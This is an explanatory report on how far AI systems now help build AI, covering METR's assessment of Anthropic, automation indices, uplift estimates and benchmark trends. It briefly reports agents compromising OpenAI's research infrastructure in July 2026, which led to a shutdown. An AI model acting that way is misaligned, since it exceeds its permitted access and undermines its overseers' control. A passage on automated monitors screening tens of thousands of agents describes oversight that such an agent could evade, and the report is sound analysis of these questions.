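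Another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so the 76% depends on Claude grading Claude's work. The standard was fairly strict, though, since a session counted only if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections.

Claude also does work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026 it made more than 800 fixes that together cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were a benefit, but they didn't save four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

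People still review code, with more and more help from AI. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before Anthropic merges it. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind previous incidents on claude.ai. Claude writes code faster than people can check it, so human review has become a bottleneck. If Anthropic let Claude approve its own code to avoid that bottleneck, it would have to accept the bugs the reviewer misses.

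### Speeding up the code that trains models

Some AI systems work directly on the process that produces them. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes as a coding agent designed to improve algorithms, including those for training the models it runs on. Engelbart wanted this "regenerative" feature in 1962. If the agent makes training cheaper, Google can afford to train a better model, and a later version of the agent can run on that model.

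These algorithms are easy to test, like the programs Engelbart wanted to start with. A computer can time each new version and check its output, so an agent can try many versions without a person judging each one. People still have to decide which algorithm is worth improving and what the new version must get right.

Since at least May 2025, Anthropic has tested how much each of its models can speed up code that trains a small AI model. The faster code must still pass the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

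Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and that it doesn't mean real training runs could be 52 times as fast. The comparison with the earlier model is more useful because both started from the same code. The comparison with people is less complete because it only covers what someone can do in a working day. A team with a month might speed up the code by far more than 4 times. Even so, Claude went from slightly below the human result to far above it in less than a year, on a task that resembles part of a researcher's job.

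### Running and reading experiments

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI judged by its own measurements that it had reached this goal.

AI agents still need a lot of help. Over roughly the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure excludes failed tasks, so if the agents succeeded at half of all tasks of that length, for example, they completed less than a quarter of them alone.

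An intervention could be a short hint or a complete change of plan, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the work people did. OpenAI's definition allows human direction, so an agent that needs help can still qualify. But a researcher who has to step in during most successful day-long tasks can't safely leave the agent alone for several days.

Researchers use agents heavily despite this. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the tenth who used it most were each using more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, which is roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. An agent can run for hours without achieving anything useful, so this doesn't amount to three extra researchers per person.

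The agents' work has also become more varied. In January, they mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, they were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. Several OpenAI teams had held office hours to help researchers with experiments that had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025, so the record wasn't due to agents alone.

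### Producing training data

It's harder to tell how much AI contributes to the data that models learn from. Transformer quotes Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI as saying at GPT-5's launch in 2025 that the model "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop" in which one model helps generate data to train the next. We can't tell from this launch remark how much of the data came from models or how much it improved them.

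Even if we knew how much training data AI wrote, we wouldn't know how much AI contributed to the result. A model can produce almost unlimited text, so AI could write most of a training set and contribute very little. A small set of difficult problems with reliable answers might contribute much more, even if people had to choose the problems and throw out the bad ones.

### Judging results and deciding what to train

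OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. On 20 July 2026, for example, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it tightened restrictions on its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

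The following week, OpenAI's reinforcement learning work used 59% less computing power on Astra-class models. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. People clearly decided what to train, but restricting one model hardly reduced the total amount of training.

Anthropic thinks people are still better at what researchers call taste, which includes knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It suggests that AI may eventually acquire taste, as it has other abilities it once lacked. The models' improvement from 51% to 64% in Anthropic's test of next steps is some evidence for that, but the 20% result on good human decisions shows that they still needed to improve a lot.

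METR reached a similar view of the division of work after reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express reports that human researchers remain in control and mostly use AI as a research assistant, although METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that METR concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

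However, AI has taken over much of the routine judging. It reviews code, scores sessions and monitors other AI. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor checked all of their actions, usually within seconds, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person. So when a company says that people supervise its agents, most of the monitoring may be automated.

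### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic tried to combine all this into one figure, the R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

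Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated in more than 90% of the work, so it collaborated under close human direction in at least 64%. None of the areas that Anthropic measured had reached AL5, the level at which, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system would find a problem, work out what to do about it, and then develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement.

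Claude can "lead" a task at AL4 even though a person chose the task, wrote the prompt and checked the result. The leader of a research project usually chooses what the project is about, so a person who reads "leads" in its ordinary sense will overestimate what Claude does.

The sudden rise may also exaggerate how much changed in six months. Suppose Claude could do 60% of each step in a typical task in February and 75% in August, and that raters count anything above 70% as leading. A large group of tasks would move from AL3 to AL4 at about the same time, even though Claude had improved by only a quarter. The share could also rise because Claude does more work that nobody would have done before, while people's work stays the same.

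Anthropic based the index on internal documents, including Slack messages, and used its own models to do the rating. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. A model could consistently give AI too much credit, for example because staff write more about what an agent did than about the thinking behind the request. A constant bias would make the 26% too high but would affect the increase since February less. The increase would be unreliable if staff had changed how they write about Claude, or if a different model had done the later ratings.

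### What the companies don't disclose

Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much of AI R&D is automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. Anthropic's index provides some data on the first, but outsiders can't compare it with OpenAI's figures because OpenAI counts how often people intervene in tasks of a certain length, while Anthropic rates how independently Claude works. One company could therefore look more automated than the other just because it used a different measure.

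Measures of code and tokens don't record who came up with the ideas, which is probably their most important gap. Changing a few lines in how a model learns might improve the next generation more than 100,000 lines of code for displaying results. If people thought of that change and AI wrote the 100,000 lines, AI would have produced nearly all the code and tokens but would deserve little credit for the better model. An agent's brief suggestion could also lead to a major improvement that a person then claims as their own.

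Chan, Padarath and colleagues argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that benchmarks of what AI can do may not reflect how much companies automate. They propose other measures, including capital's share of spending on AI R&D. If a company steadily spent more on computing power and less on researchers for the same kind of work, that would suggest machines were replacing people, and the change in spending would be harder to misjudge than survey answers. But capital's share could also rise because the company was running larger experiments.

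They also want to know whether automation helps safety research as much as it helps capabilities research. Anthropic's figures for one week in July 2026 provide a little evidence. Safety received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI R&D overall, but about 12% of what it used for AI-driven R&D. By this measure, AI-driven R&D was more focused on safety than the company's AI R&D as a whole. Anthropic warns that some safety research takes a lot of human time and little computing power, so the 6% figure would understate safety's share of its overall research effort.

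Surveys of staff are weaker evidence than records. METR (2026) reviewed the AI R&D section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk. The reviewers criticized the survey's sample size and the detail and framing of its questions. They also thought the report overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before automating all of it.

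Giving outsiders access helps only partly, because they may not be able to publish what they learn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared internal data but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is serious, since a list of what speeds up AI research would help anyone trying to speed it up, but a company that only wanted to protect its business would give the same reason.

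The figures that companies released in the summer of 2026 may have been too low even at the time. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated how much the company's progress was accelerating.

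### Which claims about self-improvement does this support?

The evidence clearly shows that AI helps with AI R&D, and the help now extends well beyond typing code. Two rival companies have published detailed records, and METR has seen some of Anthropic's internal data. The same records and data are also strong evidence that AI R&D still needs people. At both companies people set the direction, and OpenAI's researchers often have to step in even on tasks that end up succeeding.

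According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers see AI's role in AI research as the beginning of the feedback loop that Good imagined, while others see people using tools in a fairly ordinary way. These descriptions can both be accurate. A researcher who asks Claude to repair a crashed training job is using a tool, and if the job produces the next Claude, Claude has also helped to build its successor. This counts as co-improvement even if the AI didn't think of the project.

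More code, more experiments and more hours of agent time make it plausible that AI systems' work has made AI R&D measurably faster, but they don't prove it. These records also can't show whether a speed-up would sustain itself.

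## How much faster does AI make AI development?

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI development work range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain, partly because researchers measure different things. An engineer may do most of her work 12 times faster with AI, but her company's models won't improve 12 times faster, because some of her work takes as long as before, her experiments still need chips, and the models also improve for reasons unrelated to her work.

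### From one task to a whole company

If AI makes 80% of a company's research work 12 times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged, the work as a whole goes 3.75 times faster. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 20 hours for the unchanged part and about 6.7 hours for the rest. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the project would take 20 hours, a fivefold speedup.

A team can gain less from AI than its members do individually. One person's extra code may have to wait for a colleague to review it, or two people may use the time they save to try the same idea.

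The researchers also share a limited supply of chips. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa (2026) uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed of R&D is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power of 0.45. If the company's supply of chips stays the same, a 3.75-fold gain in labour makes its R&D about 2.1 times as fast.

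Even then, the company's models improve less than twice as fast, because some of their improvement comes from training with more computing power. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, better software has supplied about 42% of the growth in capabilities and extra computing power the other 58%. Making software progress 2.1 times as fast therefore speeds up overall improvement by about 45%.

| What gets faster | By how much |
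|---|---|
| The tasks that AI helps with | 12 times |
| All of the researchers' work | 3.75 times |
| R&D, with the same computing power | 2.1 times |
| Improvement in the models | 1.45 times |

The last row is the acceleration factor, the present rate of AI progress divided by an earlier rate. It can rise without any help from AI, for instance because a company has hired better researchers, so it measures how much progress has sped up but not how much of the speedup is due to AI. A measure of one person's uplift does isolate the effect of AI, but only on that person's work and not on the overall rate of progress.

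### An experiment that stopped working

The cleanest way to measure uplift is to choose at random which tasks people may use AI on. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. Tasks took them about 20% longer with AI, though they believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

These developers were using much weaker tools than people have now, so the slowdown is mostly of historical interest. The gap between what they believed and what happened matters more, because most later estimates rely on people's own reports. According to METR, this is the only known study to compare survey and experimental results for the same people using the same measure.

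METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's February 2026 announcement that it was changing the design. After talking to participants, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but selection effects had made the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

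A selection effect arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from the ones researchers want to know about. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long by hand. AI makes no difference to five of them and makes the other five four times faster. She doesn't want to risk having to do those five without AI, so she leaves them out of the experiment. The researchers find that AI has no effect, even though it has cut her working time by more than a third. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so trials like this will get harder to run as their results become more important.

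### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about AI, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said AI made their tasks three times faster. But when METR asked in three differently worded questions how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

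Gains in speed and gains in value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it without AI would have taken far longer, so the gain in speed is large, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. The gain in value is closer to what we want to know about AI R&D, but people find it harder to judge.

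METR also found that some answers were too high. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of 10 times or more. METR could look at published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 experiment.

Respondents thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's developers were slower with AI at about that time, although they were different people doing different work. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to the survey, and people who answer a long survey about AI may well be unusually keen on it. A real gain of less than 1.4 times would therefore not be surprising for these workers.

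But most respondents didn't work at companies like Anthropic, whose staff use AI more heavily and get the best models months before anyone else. METR recommends that AI companies run similar surveys and ask managers about their employees' work instead of asking the employees.

### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa tried to avoid relying on self-reports by starting from the eightfold rise in how much code Anthropic's staff merge. Kwa argues that if the new code is as good as the old, the rise implies that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher gets done.

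His simplest model assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as thinking and reading results. It treats research output as the square root of the product of code and other work. If code rises eightfold and other work doesn't change, output rises by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight.

The gain in research output depends surprisingly little on how well code can replace other kinds of work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers who can code faster will spend less time on it and more on the rest. To merge eight times as much code while cutting coding from 50% to 17% of their time, they would have to code about 23 times faster, and their research output would rise to about 2.7 times its earlier level. If code is a good replacement, they might spend 83% of their time on it. They would then need to code only 4.8 times faster,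 and output would rise to about 2.9 times its earlier level.

The weak point is assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI often writes more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as wordy, which is Kwa's rough central guess, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and the simplest model gives an uplift of 2.1. People also write more code that barely matters. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggests that the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it might have very little value, which would reduce the increase to about 2.7-fold and the uplift to 1.6.

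Kwa accepts that such effects are plausible but thinks they would have to be very large to bring the uplift below two. His central estimate is about 2.5. He notes that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

By Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of 2.8 would make R&D about 1.8 times as fast if computing power stayed the same. This helps explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling its overall pace, while an outsider looking at its code concluded that each researcher was getting more than twice as much done.

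### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's most important evidence comes from its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, putting in as much time as about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. They also saw internal surveys, forecasts for a future model, and records of how efficiently Anthropic used its chips.

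METR's access had limits. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic turned down a small number of requests for data, and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. These conflicts remain, though METR disclosed more than most company-invited reviews do.

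Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The conclusion applies to "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade.

METR hadn't expected to find this. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of its report, METR reasoned that improvements get harder to find and that progress depends on growth in computing power, so a clear acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to the newsletter thezvi. The team's surprise makes it less likely that its expectations biased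 the result.

### How METR measured the acceleration

METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to METR's report, as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

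The analysis included models that Anthropic had never released, including the three it finished training between July and October. METR could place them on the same timeline as the public models because it had the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. For studying AI R&D, this date is better than the public launch date, because a model can help build its successor as soon as researchers have it.

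The unreleased models also helped METR distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. An index that normally rises 10 points a year might rise 19 in one year because progress has sped up to nearly twice the old rate, or because one unusually good model added 9 points to the usual 10. Later models would keep up the faster pace in the first case and return to the old one in the second. Based on the public record alone, Claude Mythos could have been such a jump. The newer internal models continued to improve quickly, which made a lasting acceleration more likely.

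The headline figure still depends on choices that the confidence interval leaves out:

| Analysis | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| Main analysis, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

To combine many benchmarks into one score, researchers have to make an assumption about how hard the tasks are. A model whose score on a test rises from 40% to 80% may have improved enormously, or only a little if most of the questions are about equally difficult, since a small improvement could then be enough to get all of them right. Brinsa notes that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so we can't dismiss 1.1 just because it's at the edge of the range.

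The 1.4 estimate is a bigger problem because it lies outside the 95% interval, which covers only uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of models. METR says this estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If developers differ in how hard they train for the tests, the index partly measures that effort, and it isn't obvious which set of models gives the fairer comparison.

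From the benchmark analysis alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that Anthropic's progress had sped up without being confident that its pace had doubled. METR's judgement that the pace had roughly doubled also rests on other evidence, much of which METR couldn't publish.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

Models improve when companies train them with more computing power, so the obvious alternative explanation is that Anthropic's computing power was growing faster than before. Steady growth, even fourfold every year, couldn't explain an acceleration, because it would contribute equally to the old and new rates of improvement. The growth itself would have had to speed up, for example from fourfold to eightfold a year. METR had the company's figures for training compute and was confident that this wasn't the cause.

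This removes one explanation but leaves others. Anthropic may have hired more people, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. It may also have given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the power used to train the final models.

METR judged that factors other than AI played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of it, perhaps 80%. METR said this judgement was substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff couldn't agree on the share.

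The 80% is a share of the acceleration, so the share of total progress is much smaller. If models are improving at 1.9 times the old rate, the increase is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72. Greater use of AI would then account for about 38% of the present pace (0.72 divided by 1.9). The rest would have happened anyway, through the old rate of progress and other factors such as hiring.

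METR couldn't test this directly because it couldn't compare Anthropic with a version of the company that worked without AI. Instead, it combined the timing of the acceleration with interviews, surveys and internal measures. The timing is some evidence that AI contributed, since progress sped up as staff began to use much better models. But a company that expects AI to transform its business will probably also hire, reorganise and spend more at the same time, which would produce a similar pattern.

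### Are Anthropic's staff 12 times as productive?

In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. This was double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity differs from the company's pace. The doubling is also less dramatic than it sounds. If AI helps with 80% of the work, going from 6 to 12 times the speed on that part raises total output from 3 to 3.75 times what it would be without AI.

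One researcher said in an interview that programming a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that people now tried many more. The extra experiments could help even if most are poor, since a good idea may be among those nobody used to have time for. But comparing the number of experiments before and after will overestimate the gain, because researchers were presumably already trying the most promising ideas.

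### Do the estimates fit together?

We can reverse the example at the start of this section to calculate how much more productive Anthropic's researchers would have to be for METR's figures to make sense. The calculation below assumes that AI causes 80% of the acceleration and that Greenblatt's rule is right. It also uses Cunningham and colleagues' figures for the growth of training compute and for software. Their usual estimate for software is threefold a year, and they cite tenfold as an alternative.

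| Acceleration factor | Uplift needed if software improves threefold a year | Uplift needed if software improves tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 1.4 | 2.8 times | 2.2 times |
| 1.9 | 6.1 times | 4.2 times |
| 3 | 17 times | 10.5 times |

Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 is consistent with AI development going 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. For it to go 1.9 times as fast, AI would have to make researchers four to six times as productive across all their work. That would require a 12-fold productivity gain on 83% to 91% of that work.

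This is possible, because Kwa was writing in July about code from the spring, and Anthropic has trained better models since then. He also assumed that AI helped only with code. But an increase from 2.5 to at least 4 in about half a year would be very fast, so evidence about individual productivity fits the lower half of METR's range more easily than the upper half.

The calculation is rough and could be wrong in either direction. AI might help researchers learn more from each experiment, so the shortage of chips would matter less and a smaller uplift would be enough. Or faster research might already be using up the easy improvements, so researchers would need a larger uplift to keep up the pace.

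### Why METR's estimate could be wrong

Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind METR's estimate. METR's full report was about 100 pages long, and a table in the public version lists the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together, though thezvi reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes the case stronger. Outsiders can't tell whether a different team would have estimated 1.4 from the same evidence.

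The index is also skewed towards tasks that are easy to check. We should expect AI to improve fastest on these tasks, because companies can train models on them by rewarding correct answers. Progress could have become twice as fast on programming problems with automatic tests but sped up much less on deciding which research question to ask. If choosing research questions is the kind of ability that limits AI R&D, the index overstates how much the next generation of models will help. Models also score close to the maximum on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks, and these benchmarks do little to distinguish better models from worse ones.

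An acceleration factor is a ratio, so it depends as much on the old rate as on the new one. METR says Anthropic may have grown unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. If its index rose 10 points a year then and 19 a year afterwards, the factor is 1.9. But if a company in its position would normally have gained 13 points a year, its index is now rising only about 1.5 times as fast as normal.

METR studied only one company, Anthropic. Other companies may use AI differently or have different bottlenecks, and Anthropic's speed-up might partly come from catching up with ideas that rivals already had. Nobody has published a comparable outside assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

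Some errors could make the estimate too low. METR saw signs that certain growth rates had recently risen again, which an average over the whole year would hide. It also saw evidence that AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects. If AI takes over more research tasks, progress could accelerate further.

METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or computing power would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Seeing no obstacle after eleven weeks gives some reassurance to anyone who expects the pace to continue, but people often notice bottlenecks only when they reach them.

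### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

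METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The company could truthfully say that this was less than two, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so the public version would have misled readers into seeing a clear gap. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

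Anthropic gives later estimates in its system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models. The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times. METR's estimate of 1.9 times is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer, unreleased models.

Of the three figures, 1.5 is a minimum, and 1.7 and 1.9 come from adding more models to the same comparison, so they don't show Anthropic speeding up from week to week. If the true rate had been constant since October 2025, the extra data could still have moved the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 by chance. The estimate would also rise if the newest models were improving faster than the ones before them, and a few months of data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

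Anthropic's figures are close to METR's, and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. This agreement is weaker support than two independent studies would provide, because METR and Anthropic both used Anthropic's data and its version of the index. In the same statement, published by ETV Bharat, McCandlish promised that the company would release its analysis "in the coming weeks". That analysis could settle some of the uncertainty if it included the evidence METR relied on, but he also defended keeping the causes of the speed-up secret.

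## Is AI progress accelerating or levelling off?

The best AI models have improved at a fairly steady pace since 2024, about twice as fast as before. Evidence that progress has sped up again comes mostly from Anthropic and from computer security. Other public measures show much less of a speed-up, though there is little sign so far that progress is levelling off.

### A faster pace since 2024

The broadest public measure of AI progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the highest score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. This acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning.

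Epoch AI has also fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The record for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Reasoning models can't have caused a change that happened five months before their release, so either something else started it or the April date is slightly too early. But in both analyses, the pace changed once and progress was steady afterwards. Thirteen reasoning models set new records between September 2024 and June 2026, and all were within about two points of the line for reasoning models.

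Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks. These results are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be, because the measures cover many of the same models and all favour tasks that are easy to score.

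The best score has reached 173, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, but the record hardly moved in the summer of 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June. No model had beaten that by mid-August, when the line had reached 164.5, so progress could have seemed to be levelling off.

Part of that jump comes from changes to the index. Epoch recalculates every score when it adds models and benchmarks, and it has raised GPT-5.2's score from 153 to 155 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 150 to 152. Epoch's earlier line, extended to 12 November 2026, gives a score of 168, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1. A score of 173 by then would be high but within the range.

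### How long would a change of pace take to notice?

If the pace of improvement on the ECI doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, the best model after six months would score only 7.5 points higher than at the old pace. That is about the gap between OpenAI's o1, which scored 142.7, and GPT-5, which scored 150 and came out almost eight months later. It's a noticeable improvement, but new records arrive only every seven or eight weeks, and each can be a couple of points above or below the trend.

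We can use Epoch's range to estimate how long people would have to wait to tell whether progress had sped up. If the pace had doubled on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a typical new record would have reached the top of the range in about five months. If the pace had risen by 40%, this would have taken about a year and a half. Even then, one high score might just come from an unusually good model, so people would need to see several.

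A complete halt would become clear much sooner than a gradual slowdown. If no model had beaten Claude Fable 5, its score would have fallen below the range in mid-September, just over three months after its release.

### Time horizons

METR originally estimated that AI models' time horizons were doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* uses METR's January 2026 update to estimate that they have grown about tenfold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a smaller change, with capabilities growing 40% faster from October 2024. METR's first estimate of the faster trend relied on only six models, so it was better evidence that growth had sped up than of how much.

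UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a similar trend in cybersecurity. Before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the length of task that AI could complete was doubling every 4.1 to 5 months. The estimate stayed within that range when the institute left out any single model. But the institute had few human completion times to compare with on its six longest tasks.

Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb that a five-point rise in the ECI goes with a doubling of METR's time horizon. At the ECI's growth rate of 14 or 15 points a year, the horizon should double about every four months, which is close to what METR and UK AISI found.

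In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested a test. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 14-hour tasks half the time and one-hour tasks 80% of the time. If Mythos Preview was as far ahead as Anthropic's own index implied, Todd expected it to complete tasks of about 40 hours half the time and six hours 80% of the time. Nobody could properly check the 40-hour prediction, because METR's longest test task takes 30 hours and METR considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours.

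METR put the second number at three hours, half what Todd expected but three times his figure for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. A threefold rise would normally take about six months, so Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend on this measure. But it was only one model, and Todd thought Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power to train it. Mythos cost customers about five times as much to use as Opus 4.6, which suggests it was about five times as large.

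Growth in time horizons could also accelerate without any speed-up in AI R&D. Todd reports that many people expect this, because a model that can plan and correct its mistakes for several weeks should be able to keep going for several months. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that a junior programmer who can build a major feature alone can't necessarily lead a project with a million lines of code.

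### Why one company can speed up when the field doesn't

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed doesn't contradict the steady trend for the whole field, because Anthropic started from behind. In September 2025 its best model was 3.1 ECI points behind GPT-5, and by June 2026 it held the record. Epoch's scores give these average rates:

| Period | Anthropic's best model, points a year | Field's best model, points a year |
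|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to September 2025 | 12.9 | 14.8 |
| September 2025 to June 2026 | 22.4 | 18.0 |
| September 2025 to mid-August 2026 | 17.9 | 14.3 |

Anthropic's rate of progress rose by 74% if we measure up to the day it released Claude Fable 5, but by only 38% if we measure up to two months later, when Fable 5 was still its best model. The field's rate rose by about a fifth with the first end date and fell slightly with the second. These figures support an acceleration at Anthropic, but its size depends heavily on the end date.

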